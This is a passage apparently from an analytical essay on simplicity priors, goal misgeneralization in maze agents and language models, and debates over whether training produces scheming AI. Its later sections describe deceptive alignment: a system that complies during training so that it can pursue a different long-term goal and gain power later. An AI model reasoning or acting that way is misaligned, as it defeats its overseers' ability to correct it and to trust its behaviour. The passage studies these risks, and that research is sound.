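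*Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) found that the large version of Chronos, a time-series model, chose the simpler of two continuations more consistently than smaller versions did. Simplicity bias therefore does not necessarily fade as models grow.

Even an accurate average may not predict the result of one training run. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) examined 79 transformers that had learned to turn English statements into questions. Two rules fitted the training data, one that moves the first auxiliary verb and one that moves the main clause's auxiliary verb. All 79 models were perfect on data like the training data, but they differed from one another on sentences where the two rules give different results. In a related task with brackets, most models fell into clusters that matched the two expected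 rules, but a third cluster followed a heuristic that matched neither. A forecast for a single system should therefore assign probabilities to the candidate rules and leave some probability for rules not on the list.

### From a feature to a goal

In most of these experiments, the network makes a single choice of label, which is too little to establish a goal. Cruz and colleagues' models come closer to having goals because they learned from reward. But the feature a model relied on, such as the dash, only determined whether it wrote positive or negative text, and producing that feature was not the model's goal.

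An agent that responds to the position of a wall might be trying to reach the wall, avoid it, or use it as a landmark on the way to a coin. All three goals require the same feature, so predicting that the agent will use the wall's position doesn't determine which goal it will have. It also matters when the feature is measured. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) reports that training a model not to rely on a bias can make the bias easier for a probe to extract. A probe applied after training can therefore suggest that the model relies on the bias even when training has reduced that reliance.

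Evidence that a system ignores a feature is more decisive. If moving the coin or making it invisible never changes what an agent does, the agent is not seeking the coin in those situations, even if a probe can easily find the coin in its activations. To show that an agent does seek the coin, a researcher has to block the usual route, or put the coin where reaching it takes different actions, and check whether the agent still reaches it.

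## Predicting which goal a reinforcement learning agent will pursue

Agents that can choose between objects are closer to the problem of rival goals than classifiers are. Brown and Young trained maze agents in one or two stages and tried to predict from that training history alone what each agent would seek in new mazes. The agents chose consistently enough that one score per object described their preferences well.

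### Agents trained to reach one object

Each training episode took place in a new 8 × 8 maze that contained a goal object of fixed colour and shape, such as a red cross. The agent earned one point for reaching the object, which ended the episode, and lost a tenth of a point for every other step. A stage lasted 3 million steps. Brown and Young trained 12 agents for a single stage, one for each combination of three colours and four shapes. They then trained copies of each agent for a second stage with one of eight goals, bringing the total to 108 agents. Another 190 agents trained with a distractor, an object that did not affect the reward.

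In a maze that contains only a red cross, at least four goals earn full reward: reach the red cross, reach anything red, reach any cross, or reach any object. The tests distinguished between these goals by offering the agent two objects at a time, some with a colour or shape that no goal object had during training. The scores were nearly 90% accurate, excluding near-ties, in which the agent reached the two objects almost equally often.

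Brown and Young measured how much an agent valued a feature by averaging its scores over all the objects with that feature. Some features had much more influence than others. The agent trained on red crosses strongly preferred crosses to red things, while the agent trained on red diamonds strongly preferred red things and only weakly preferred diamonds. Shape usually mattered more than colour. The cross was the strongest feature and black the weakest, probably because the maze walls are also black.

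Agents often kept values from the first stage of training after the second. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still strongly favoured blue things and diamonds, although neither feature brought it any reward in the second stage.

Existing values could also block new ones. When an agent had already trained on a red object of another shape, training it on red crosses strengthened its preference for red. It came to value crosses much less than an agent that had trained only on red crosses, probably because an agent that already seeks red things will also reach red crosses and has little left to learn. The learning curves fit this explanation. Reward often dropped when the goal changed, but sometimes it didn't, because the agent already pursued a feature of the new goal.

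### Colour, shape and random seeds

Langosco and colleagues trained agents to reach a yellow line, then offered them a yellow gem and a red line. The agents usually went for the gem, which seemed to show that they prefer colour to shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a flaw in that test. The game shrinks each picture before the agent receives it, which made the lines disappear about half the time but the gems only about 20% of the time. Ramanauskas and Şimşek built simpler 5 × 5 mazes with clearly visible objects and trained over 1,000 agents.

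The agents receive each picture as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue light. A yellow object is bright in both the red and the green grid, so an agent can find it using either. Of 100 agents that trained on the yellow line, most still preferred the yellow gem to a red line. But when the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose the line. The 100 agents differed only in the random seed, which set their starting weights and training mazes.

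Ramanauskas and Şimşek proposed that each agent had settled on one colour channel more or less arbitrarily. On plain black backgrounds, the agents divided about evenly between a red line and a green line. An agent's preference between these lines accounted for 56% of the variation in its preference between the yellow gem and the red line. But the proposal does not explain the results for agents trained on a red line against a black background. That line is visible in only one channel, so these agents should have had no choice of channel. Yet when offered a yellow line and a red gem, they also divided about evenly, and the researchers could not explain why.

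Description length predicts the agents' goals fairly well here if the language has a word for each colour channel. "Bright in the red channel" and "bright in the green channel" are equally short, and both fit training on a yellow line. An Occam prior would therefore give them equal odds, and the agents on black backgrounds did split roughly evenly. But it can't predict which channel a particular agent will use. Rare outcomes are even harder to predict, such as the one agent, out of 512 trained on a white line, that strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well.

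Brown and Young trained each agent with only one random seed, which limits how much weight to give any single agent. They argue that their many similar training histories serve much the same purpose as repeated runs. That is reasonable for averages over many agents, but the difference between the agents trained on red crosses and those trained on red diamonds could be partly due to chance.

### Latent policy gradients

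Brown and Young's prediction method, which they call latent policy gradients, replaces the agent's 4.8 million weights with ten hidden numbers, or latent values, and simulates how training changes them. It works as follows:

1. Calculate the value of an object as V = φ · Sw. Here φ is a list of ten zeros and ones that marks the object's colour and shape, w is the list of latent values, and S is the saliency matrix, a fixed table that determines how strongly the latent values affect each feature.
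2. Convert values into choices. An agent alone with one object reaches it with probability p = e^V / (1 + e^V). With two objects, the chances of reaching the first, the second or neither are in the ratio e^V₁ : e^V₂ : 1.
3. Simulate a training stage by changing w in 100 small steps, each in the direction that most increases p + τh(p). The entropy h(p) is highest when p is one half, so this term stops the value from growing without limit.
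4. If there is another stage, begin it with the w that the previous stage produced.

An outer loop adjusts S, τ and the initial latent value until the predicted choices match the observed ones as closely as possible. All 298 agents share these parameters, which total 57 numbers. The off-diagonal entries of S let training on one feature raise or lower the value of another, an effect that Brown and Young observed in the agents.

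The simulated training has a simple geometry when there is no distractor. Each step moves w in the direction Sᵀφ, and the movement stops when the goal's value reaches 1/τ. If the stage runs to completion, the result is

w_new = w_old + [(1/τ − V_old) / |Sᵀφ|²] Sᵀφ

This is the projection of w_old onto the set of points where the goal has value 1/τ, meaning the point in that set nearest to w_old. Training in several stages is therefore approximately a series of projections, each starting where the last one ended.

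### An example with two features

Suppose that only red and cross matter, and that S has a 2 for red, a 3 for cross and zeros elsewhere. Let 1/τ be 1.43 and let both latent values start at zero. (These numbers are invented, but they are close to the fitted ones.)

Training on red crosses stops when 2w_red + 3w_cross = 1.43. The squared length of Sᵀφ is 4 + 9 = 13, so the formula gives w = (1.43/13) × (2, 3) = (0.22, 0.33). The value of red is then 2 × 0.22 = 0.44 and the value of cross is 3 × 0.33 = 0.99. In general, training divides any remaining shortfall in the goal's value among its features in proportion to their squared saliencies, here 4 to 9.

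Another stage could reward the agent for reaching red objects of any shape. If this stage comes first, red gets the full 1.43. A red cross then already has the value at which training stops, so the second stage changes nothing and cross stays at zero. If it comes second, red rises from 0.44 to 1.43 and cross keeps its 0.99. The last column of the table shows how often the agent, if it reaches one of the two, would choose a red object that isn't a cross over a cross that isn't red.

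| Training | Value of red | Value of cross | Chooses red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red crosses | 0.44 | 0.99 | 37% |
| Any red object, then red crosses | 1.43 | 0 | 81% |
| Red crosses, then any red object | 1.43 | 0.99 | 61% |

Blocking is complete in the second row only because red was the first goal's only feature. In the experiments, every goal also had a shape. If the first goal is a red diamond and diamonds have the same saliency as red, each feature gets 0.715. A red cross is then 0.715 short of its full value, and cross gets 9/13 of that, or about 0.50. This is half of what cross gets when the agent trains only on red crosses. Brown and Young observed the same pattern, with a stronger value for red and a much weaker one for crosses.

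### The description-length forecast

To compare this with an Occam prior, we can describe each goal using two bits to specify whether colour and shape matter, followed by the value of each one that does. With four colours and six shapes, specifying a colour takes another 2 bits and specifying a shape takes about 2.6.

| Goal | Length in bits | Prior probability |
|---|---|---|
| Reach any object | 2.0 | 69% |
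| Reach anything red | 4.0 | 17% |
| Reach any cross | 4.6 | 11% |
| Reach the red cross | 6.6 | 3% |

All four goals fit training on red crosses equally well, so these probabilities remain the forecast after training. The forecast is poor. It gives the highest probability to "reach any object", but Brown and Young's agents typically didn't pursue most objects. It also ranks red above crosses, while the agent favoured crosses. Training on red diamonds would produce the same forecast, because all shapes have equally long names. In the fitted saliency matrix, however, the strength of cross (the counterpart of the 9 in the example) is 8.9, while diamond's is 3.5 and black's is 1.6.

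A defender of description length can object that the language is a poor choice. If the rules referred to pixels instead of named features, "black" would need a longer description, because the rule would have to exclude the walls. Regret would be a better test, since it depends on how quickly this kind of network learns each feature. Brown and Young interpret the strengths in their matrix as learning rates, so regret might well rank the features in the same order, but they did not measure it. Defining the description lengths from the matrix would be close to the trivial definition of simplicity, because the matrix was fitted to the preferences that the lengths are supposed to explain.

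No choice of language can remove the difficulty with order. When an agent trains on data D₁ and then D₂, the two-part total for a hypothesis H is

L(H) + L(D₁|H) + L(D₂|H)

Swapping the order of the training stages does not change the total description length, so a two-part code must predict the same goal for both agents in the last two rows of the earlier table. The natural prediction is "reach anything red", which is short and fits both stages. This is correct for the agent that trained on red objects first, but it misses that the other agent still values crosses.

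### How much the order matters

Brown and Young found strong order effects in the real agents when two goals shared a feature. The agents often valued crosses much less when the cross appeared in the second goal than when it appeared in the first. Order made no large difference when the goals shared no feature. The projections explain this if training on one feature doesn't affect another, because goals with no shared feature then move w in perpendicular directions, and neither training stage changes the effect of the other.

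The researchers also tested two variants of their method. One ignores the order of the stages by training the latent values on all of them at once, and the other uses only the last stage. The loss in the table is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average extra code length needed to record what the agents did using the predicted probabilities instead of the observed ones. For the second column of losses, the researchers fitted the method to single-stage agents and tested its predictions on two-stage agents.

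| Version | Loss, fitted to all agents | Loss, predicting two-stage agents | Preferred object correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.151 | 0.185 | 87.7% |
| Ignores order | 0.153 | 0.202 | 87.1% |
| Last stage only | 0.204 | 0.264 | 77.3% |
| All outcomes equally likely | 0.368 | 0.378 | – |

No method that adds separate values for colour and shape could get the loss for all agents below 0.125. The full method achieves 89% of the possible improvement over equal probabilities, and the version that ignores order achieves 88%. Brown and Young conclude that order effects are real but account for a fairly small part of the variation, though they add that their model may not yet describe those effects correctly.

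The difference is small partly because many of the training histories left little room for order effects. The two goals shared exactly one feature in only 40 of the 96 two-stage histories without distractors. Fitting the saliency matrix to all the agents can also hide errors in how a version handles order. Fitting it to single-stage agents and then predicting two-stage ones is a stricter test, because all the versions are identical when there is only one stage. In that test, ignoring order raised the loss by 0.017, eight times as much as in the first column.

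A forecaster who knows every goal an agent trained on, but not their order, therefore loses much less accuracy than one who knows only the last goal. This supports using description length as a predictor, since it can take account of all the data but not their order. However, the evidence comes from one network architecture, one training algorithm and small mazes, with at most two training stages of equal length. The percentages in the table also depend on which near-ties the researchers exclude. When they left out the chance that an agent reaches neither object, the full method's 87.7% fell to 79.0%.

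### Can an earlier stage supply the code for the next?

A description-length forecast can account for the order of training stages by letting each stage change the code. In Brown and Young's model this works exactly, at least for stages that run to completion. Each such stage is a projection, which makes the smallest change to w that gives the new goal its full value. A two-part code would choose the same point if the number of bits needed to describe w were proportional to its squared distance from where the previous stage ended. After training on red objects, continuing the same behavior takes no bits to describe and already earns full reward on red crosses.

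This differs from ordinary Bayesian updating, in which the posterior after one stage becomes the prior for the next. A Bayesian learner would reach the same conclusion in either order because it keeps all the evidence from the first stage, whereas the projection keeps only the point at which that stage ended.

Language models provide some evidence for the same idea. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to copy given answers. In one experiment, a small network had to label a handwritten digit with any digit of the same parity. A picture of a 4 could be labelled 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8, so many different ways of answering earned full reward. Reinforcement learning tended to find solutions close in KL divergence to the network's original outputs, while supervised training on an arbitrary choice of correct answers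 moved the network much further. The same difference appeared in a language model with 3 billion parameters. The paper attributes it to the fact that reinforcement learning samples the model's own answers, and so can only strengthen answers the model already gives with some probability.

These results suggest that reinforcement learning picks a solution with a short description in a code defined by the starting model. The idea works less well for supervised fine-tuning, because the supplied answers can take the model far from its starting point. Shenfeld and colleagues measured closeness in outputs on the new task, where two goals can produce the same outputs even if they produce different ones elsewhere.

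#### Odds that change while goals tie

An Occam prior also implies that the odds between two goals stay fixed while they earn equal reward. Reinforcement learning can behave differently. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, a 2026 post from the research group where Young works, considers a system that acts on one of several motives. Training raises the score θᵢ behind each motive at the rate

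pᵢ × (rᵢ − r̄)

where pᵢ is the motive's current probability, rᵢ is the reward it earns and r̄ is the average reward. If two motives earn equal reward, the second factor is the same for both, so the score of the more probable one grows faster. Its advantage keeps increasing for as long as some less successful motive remains.

Suppose two successful motives begin with probabilities of 6% and 3%, and a motive that always fails has the other 91%. Under these equations, the odds between the successful motives rise from 2:1 to about 28:1 by the time the failing motive's probability drops to 1%. A Bayesian learner would keep the odds at 2:1. In Geodesic's simulations, runs that began with different mixtures of an aligned and a misaligned motive had indistinguishable success rates throughout training, but behaved differently outside it. When updates came from small samples of behaviour, chance in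 the first few steps could also decide which of two equally likely actions became dominant. Geodesic stresses that these toy models don't prove the same happens in language models.

In this model, training does eventually favor the option with the higher reward, but a real training run may stop first or never sample that option. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning usually improved language models' decisions about when to switch tools. But when a language model rarely tried switching, training kept rewarding the usual tool and removed between a quarter and a half of the small probability the model had given to the alternative.

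An earlier stage affects the next stage's data as well as its code. *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (2026) gives this as the reason swapping two stages of a language model's training changes the result. A forecaster therefore can't treat the agent's second-stage data, D₂, as fixed when calculating L(D₂|H).

The code an earlier stage has left behind is also hard to identify. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared language models that were matched on instruction following, refusal of harmful requests and general capability, but differed in the last part of their pretraining. The same further training changed them in different ways. Tests of a model's current behaviour may therefore be a poor guide to which goals it will learn most easily next.

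### A useless key

A pretrained language model may bring goals from earlier training to a task that doesn't reward them. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this with GPT-OSS-20B, a small model OpenAI released in 2025. The model received a maze as text and had to reach a goal square in as few steps as possible. When a locked door blocked the way, it always fetched the key and reached the goal.

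The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs. It made few mistakes in these mazes, but 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. In another maze, two routes to the goal were equally short and one of them contained a useless key. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs and reached the goal in 71.4%, slightly less than the 75.5% in the same maze without a key.

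Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned in earlier training to associate keys with progress in games. In a code based on that training, "fetch the key, then reach the goal" might have a short description even though the key serves no purpose. Langosco and colleagues' key-collecting agent was different because it had earned its rewards by using keys in the same game.

A simpler possible explanation is that the model followed an instruction in the prompt too broadly. The prompt described how keys and doors work even when the maze had no door, and told the model to pick up the key before trying to open a door. The 67.3% is also hard to interpret without knowing how often the model took the same route when there was no key on it. Repeating the test with an unfamiliar symbol in place of the key, and a prompt that doesn't mention keys, would help show whether the model was acting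 on an old association or misreading the instructions.

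## Arguments that simplicity favours unintended goals

The experiments so far tested small systems against goals that a researcher could list. Several theoretical arguments about more capable systems start from an Occam prior and conclude that training will tend to produce goals nobody intended. Each depends on at least one unsettled empirical premise.

### Search as compression

If training favours short descriptions, it may favour systems that search for ways to achieve a goal over systems that store their responses. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) argued that a hard task can require more responses than a system could store compactly. A short objective, together with a procedure that searches for actions scoring well on it, can generate the same responses.

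A reader used chess as an example in the online discussion of *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, a 2024 essay by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that each position allows 32 moves, so that recording one move takes 5 bits, and that a program containing the rules, a search procedure and the definition of winning takes 10,000 bits. The program is then shorter than a table of moves once there are more than 2,000 positions to cover. For a million positions, the table takes 5 million bits, while the program still takes 10,000.

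However, this comparison leaves out running time. A short program that examines every continuation of a chess game would take far too long to finish, and a network with a fixed number of layers can do only a fixed amount of computation before each output. A language model that writes out intermediate steps can search for longer, so the limit is looser for it than for the classifiers in most simplicity experiments.

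A table can also be compressed without search. The usual method for adding two numbers, for example, is very short and has no objective. In chess, 200 rules of thumb at 40 bits each would take 8,000 bits, and if they gave the same moves as the search program, they would be the shorter description. Belrose and Pope cite Beren Millidge's argument that a system whose goal is fully separable from the machinery for achieving it has to keep information that is useless for its current goal. Training on one task would tend to remove such information.

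Even if a system searches, its internal objective may be a poor guide to its behaviour. Belrose and Pope imagine a hospital planner that asks a language model for N plans and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. If N is very large, they expect plans that exploit errors in the classifier, such as cleaning the operating theatre constantly and never operating. They do not expect the planner to blackmail the hospital into cancelling surgery.

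A simple bound supports them for this design. If the language model produces a certain plan with probability p, the chance that it is among the N candidates is at most Np. For p = 2^−40 and N = 1,000, the planner will choose that plan less than once in a billion attempts, however well it scores. The bound doesn't cover systems that build a plan step by step and keep the best partial plans, because they can reach plans that random sampling would almost never produce.

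Researchers do not yet know whether training on hard tasks mainly produces search or rules of thumb. If it mainly produces rules of thumb, the system may have no stored goal whose length a forecaster could measure, although a goal might still summarise its behaviour.

### Scheming and the shortest long-term goal

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, defines scheming as performing well in training in order to gain power later, either for the system itself or for other AIs. Suppose a system wants as many gold coins as possible over the whole future, and understands that training will alter it if it behaves badly. It may do whatever training rewards for now so that it can collect coins later. A system with almost any other long-term goal could earn full reward in the same way, so an enormous number of goals fit the training data.

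For a system to scheme, it must understand its training process, its goal must extend beyond the period that training rewards, and performing well must help it gain power. Carlsmith especially doubts the third condition, because training might keep changing the system's goal even if it performs well. He still puts the probability at about 25% that scheming would be a substantial part of why a system performs well, if developers used standard methods and varied, long tasks to train a goal-directed system somewhat more capable than humans.

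Hubinger (2022) argues in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* that an Occam prior favours scheming, which he calls deceptive alignment. He assumes that training is varied enough to remove every system that misunderstands the designers' objective. This leaves three kinds of system, all of which perform perfectly.

| System | Why it performs well | What its goal must specify |
|---|---|---|
| Internally aligned | It wants what the designers want | The whole training objective |
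| Corrigibly aligned | It wants to find out what the designers want and do it | The right source of instructions |
| Deceptively aligned | It wants something else and complies for strategic reasons | Any long-term objective |

Hubinger then splits the description of each system into parts:

L(system) = L(world model) + L(search procedure) + L(goal)

All three systems need the same knowledge of the world and ability to plan, so only the last term differs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the training objective takes 500 bits, the reference to a source of instructions takes 60, and the shortest long-term goal takes 10. The deceptive system then has prior odds of 2^50 to 1 over the corrigible one and 2^490 to 1 over the internally aligned one. A more complicated training objective lengthens the descriptions of the two aligned systems but not the deceptive system's.

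A schemer also has to work out that it should comply. Hubinger thinks this takes computation but adds nothing to the description length, because the system can derive the conclusion each time it runs instead of storing it in its weights. Carlsmith is less sure, and suggests that the extra reasoning could require additional parameters. He also guesses that the reasoning's harm to performance substantially outweighs any benefit from having a simpler goal.

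Hubinger accepts that a preference for fast computation would count against scheming, but expects that preference to weaken because it generalises badly. His evidence is a translation experiment in which the smallest networks that could fit the training data did worst on new data. This evidence is ambiguous because a smaller network both does less computation and has fewer weights to list, so the same result could count against choosing the network with the shortest list of weights.

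The calculation assumes low path dependence, meaning that similar training runs end at the same simple solution regardless of the route they take. Hubinger leans slightly towards this view. He cites Mingard and colleagues' comparison of training with random sampling, and networks that suddenly learn an exact rule for arithmetic after a long period of apparently aimless training. He also cites evidence against it, which is that copies of BERT given the same further training generalised very differently.

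He makes a separate argument for the case of high path dependence that relies little on description length. An agent that already wants gold coins in the current episode needs only a small change to want them forever. If it understands its training, this change immediately gives it a reason to comply in every respect, so its reward rises sharply. After that, no long-term goal earns more reward than another, so training puts little pressure on the agent to change its goal.

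Hubinger describes the alignment problem as some number of bits "underwater", and says nobody knows the number. Ten bits would mean odds of about 1,000 to 1 in favour of a deceptive system, which he thinks a fairly simple change to training might overcome. Ten thousand bits might require a completely different training process.

Two premises of the simplicity argument are empirical. One is that training selects among equally successful systems by description length, regardless of the path training takes. The other is that a capable network has a goal separate enough from its other parts that the goal's description can be lengthened or shortened on its own.

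### The cost of pointing at a concept

A goal such as "follow instructions honestly and helpfully" seems long because explaining honesty to someone unfamiliar with it would take many words, but a capable language model already has the concept. Carlsmith first estimates how many parameters the concept could take up. If at most 1% of a trillion-parameter model represents concepts as complex as honesty, and the model has at least 10,000 of them, each takes up at most a million parameters on average. Replacing honesty with a one-parameter goal would save about a millionth of the model's parameters.

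Even this saving is illusory, because a schemer also needs the concept of honesty to represent what its trainers want. Following a 2023 paper by Hubinger and colleagues, Carlsmith argues that the relevant quantity is the description length a goal adds once the world model is in place. This is the conditional description length, K(goal | world model). Like the measure Ebtekar and colleagues proposed, it counts only information the system does not already have.

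A goal could then consist of little more than "pursue that" and a pointer to a concept. Carlsmith compares the concepts to entries in a database, with "pleasure" at position 15 and the Japanese aesthetic idea of wabi-sabi at position 125,355. Writing the first number takes 4 bits and the second takes 17, so specifying wabi-sabi as a goal takes 13 more bits, however many parameters the network uses to represent the concept. Nobody knows whether networks store concepts even roughly this way, or whether complicated concepts are harder to point at than simple ones.

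Carlsmith thinks the simplicity argument is strongest when it concerns only the pointers to goals. If the intended goal is at position 12,634 and some goal that would motivate scheming is among the first 100, the intended goal takes about 7 more bits to specify than the other. A great many goals could motivate scheming, so at least one of them is likely to have a short pointer.

#### Fifty bits

To estimate how large the difference could be, Carlsmith supposes that the model has 2^50 concepts, or about 10^15. Each concept could have its own 50-bit string, so an efficient code needs at most 50 bits on average. If the intended goal has a pointer of average length and each bit takes one parameter, pointing to the intended goal takes at most 50 more parameters than pointing to the simplest possible alternative. That is one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model. Carlsmith presents this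 estimate as an aid to intuition and expects the details to be tricky.

Whether 50 bits is a small difference depends on why training favours simplicity. Carlsmith is most convinced by the explanation that a simpler goal frees parameters for other uses that earn reward, and 50 parameters out of a trillion would earn almost nothing. But if training picks networks in proportion to an Occam prior, a 50-bit difference gives odds of 2^50 to 1, or about 10^15 to 1, regardless of the size of the rest of the network. Mingard and colleagues' experiments with small classifiers fit the Occam prior explanation better. Nobody has measured how much a one-bit difference between pointers changes the odds in a large pretrained model.

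Fifty bits is also an upper limit on the difference only if the intended goal needs to point to just one concept. If it combined ten concepts, its pointers could take 500 bits. Hubinger argues that the right source of instructions is hard to specify, because "what this person says", "what the person in that chair says" and "what the head of the company says" may all coincide for most of training. He compares this to a duckling that learns to follow the first thing it sees, which is usually but not always its mother.

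A schemer still has to identify what training rewards before it can comply. Another system could use the same reasoning but have the goal of doing whatever training rewards, which would require only a pointer to the result of that reasoning. Such a system might exploit mistakes in the reward, but it would not be scheming. So the length of the intended goal can overstate how much simpler a schemer is than every other system that performs well.

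### Maximising hydrogen

Carlsmith suggests checking what else a strong simplicity prior would predict. Suppose that training strongly favours short goals, that a scheming system can get high reward with almost any long-term goal, and that the path of training doesn't matter. Training should then produce something close to the shortest possible long-term goal, even if that goal had nothing to do with the training tasks. If "maximise hydrogen" were the shortest, a system trained only to collect gold coins would adopt that goal.

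Carlsmith is sceptical of this prediction, partly because he doubts that one can ignore the path training takes. Most accounts of scheming describe a goal with an obvious link to training, such as getting gold things over all time. Human goals are also related to reproductive success in ways we can understand, although Carlsmith notes that evolution may be especially path-dependent.

The experiments with simpler agents give his doubts limited support. Brown and Young's maze agents came to value colours and shapes from their training, and they typically did not adopt the shorter goal of reaching any object. But those agents could not have reasoned about their training, so an unrelated goal would have reduced their reward. A fair test needs a system that would earn just as much reward with an unrelated goal.

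A defender of the simplicity argument can reply that concepts used often in training get shorter pointers, so gold coins would have a shorter pointer than hydrogen. Carlsmith answers that the intended goal and reward also get shorter pointers, since they are especially prominent in training. The reply therefore makes the predicted goals more plausible but may also remove much of the schemer's advantage.

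Simplicity arguments are also in tension with the idea that a schemer complies to protect its goal. If training keeps pushing every goal towards the shortest one, a schemer with a slightly longer goal will lose it even if it complies, so it has less reason to comply. Carlsmith reports Hubinger's answer that such a system might still reason that training could turn out to favour it. Carlsmith doubts this would persuade a system that can tell its goal isn't the shortest.

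It is also unclear why a useful preference for simplicity should extend to goals. A network that prefers simple explanations will predict the world better if the world's patterns are simple. But Carlsmith points out that, unless some form of moral realism is true, there is no "true goal" for a simple goal to approximate. Training might still favour simple goals as a side effect of favouring simple functions in general, but the predictive success of simple explanations gives no independent reason to expect this.

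How strongly a capable system's goals depend on what was prominent in its training is an empirical question. If the dependence is strong, it would count against the hydrogen prediction, and a forecaster would have to measure pointer lengths after training or estimate them from the training data.

### What counting arguments count

The claim that a schemer can have many different goals also leads to an argument that does not explicitly use simplicity. In what Carlsmith calls the strict counting argument, many goals would make a system scheme, but only a few specific goals would make it perform well without scheming, so there are "more" schemers among successful systems and training will probably produce one. He gives more weight to a looser version, in which the many ways of ending up with a schemer justify taking the possibility seriously unless there is some reason training would avoid it.

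Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks cannot generalise. They consider a network trained on 992 problems that each involve adding two four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible problems, each with 19,999 possible answers, so about 10^430,096,561 functions answer all 992 training problems correctly. Almost all of these functions give nonsense on the other problems, but in practice networks do learn to add.

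Networks can represent functions that fit their training data but fail on other data. Belrose and Pope describe work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks to do this. In one example, the failing networks scored below 53% on a two-way choice, while an ordinary network trained on the same data scored 98.5%. The failing networks were often close to the ordinary one in weight space.

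#### Functions and programs

Hubinger's main reply, in the discussion under the essay, is that one should count programs or weight settings, and that counting functions gives the wrong answer. His example is fitting points that lie on a line. A great many programs draw the same line, because one can add comments or other unused code to a short program that draws it. Counting functions counts the line only once, against an enormous number of functions that memorise the points and do something arbitrary elsewhere.

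Another commenter imagines a network as a one-megabyte file of code, which is 8 million bits. If memorising the training data takes half the file, the other 4 million bits are free, so 2^4,000,000 files memorise the data. A general rule that takes 1,000 bits leaves 7,999,000 bits free, so 2^7,999,000 files implement it, which is 2^3,999,000 times as many. Each bit saved doubles the number of files, just as an Occam prior doubles a hypothesis's weight for each bit saved.

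Counting programs therefore predicts that networks will learn to add, and the overfitting example does not refute this kind of counting argument. In their second parody, Belrose and Pope suggest that memorising the training data and giving a constant answer to everything else is simpler than generalising. Under a two-part code it is more complex, because the 992 memorised answers alone take about 14,200 bits and a program for addition can be far shorter. A schemer doesn't need to store a table of answers, since it can work out the rewarded ones from its knowledge of the world.

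By the same arithmetic, the number of goals of each kind can matter even when all goals are equally long. Suppose that all 2^50 concepts have 50-bit pointers and that 1% of them would motivate scheming. The intended goal then has weight 2^−50 and the scheming goals together have weight 0.01, so the odds in favour of scheming are about 10^13 to 1. Hubinger's talk compares only the simplest goal of each kind, which he considers a good approximation under simplicity priors. In this example, that comparison would give even odds.

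A universal programming language reduces the discrepancy between counting and simplicity arguments, because it permits a short program that picks a goal at random. A commenter on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* describes a program that contains only "the goal is" and reads the goal from the random bits that follow. The commenter calls counting and simplicity two sides of the same coin in that setting. It is unknown whether anything in a neural network corresponds to such a program.

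#### Which measure does training use?

Belrose and Pope's more general objection is to the principle of indifference, the rule that one should give every possibility equal probability when there is no reason to favour any. The resulting probabilities depend on how one divides up the possibilities. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the chance that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in it. Joining two random points on the circumference gives 1/3. Choosing a random point on a radius and drawing the chord through it at right angles to the radius gives 1/2. Choosing a random point in the disc as the chord's midpoint gives 1/4.

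The answer depends on how one draws the chord. Similarly, the share of goals that would lead to scheming depends on whether one samples goals, programs, weight settings or training runs. The post adds an example from biology. Among all DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, only a tiny fraction might give it legs, yet natural selection readily produces intelligent animals with legs.

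A commenter on that post objects that friendly goals would be rare under almost any sampling method without a built-in preference for them. This is plausible for random weights, but training adds a great deal of information. The post's author agrees that counting is some evidence, but thinks it gets weaker the less the sampling method resembles actual training.

Carlsmith responds to Belrose and Pope that rejecting the principle of indifference altogether leaves too little to reason with. If one of a town's 1,000 residents is a murderer, and nothing else is known, it seems right to give each resident a low probability of being the murderer. Belrose and Pope would need to explain in some other way why that is reasonable and why similar caution about scheming is not. This response supports Carlsmith's looser argument for giving scheming some weight, but it doesn't determine how much.

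Belrose and Pope also give positive reasons to expect little scheming. Networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes slightly, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle signs that it could succeed. They add that deep networks act like collections of shallower ones, which would make long chains of reasoning difficult. They put the probability of scheming arising spontaneously at perhaps 0.1%. The evidence seems too weak for such a low figure. A language model must already respond to small changes in its input, such as the addition of "not", and it can follow a long chain of reasoning by writing down the steps.

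Belrose and Pope disagree with Hubinger more deeply about what a goal is. They regard a goal as a summary of behaviour, so they see no reason to count goals before asking what behaviour training produces. They discuss the philosopher Jerry Fodor's puzzle about whether a frog snaps at flies or at small black dots, which were nearly always flies where frogs evolved. They think the question has no precise answer, and that evolution only had to produce frogs that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet.

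That is reasonable while the situations stay the same. But if someone throws black pellets at the frog, the two descriptions predict different behaviour, and a forecaster needs to know which is right even if both are only summaries. One can accept Belrose and Pope's view of goals and still ask which untested behaviours training favours.

The dispute is therefore about which measure training applies to behaviours or goals that perform equally well. Hubinger acknowledges that he has no airtight argument that deception is likely in neural networks, and that many of his assumptions could be wrong. In CoinRun, moving the coin in 2% of levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour, which favours a measure under which the intended goal is fairly common. However, an argument in which almost every goal can earn full reward applies only to systems capable of scheming, and the CoinRun agents were not.

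### Agents inside the universal prior

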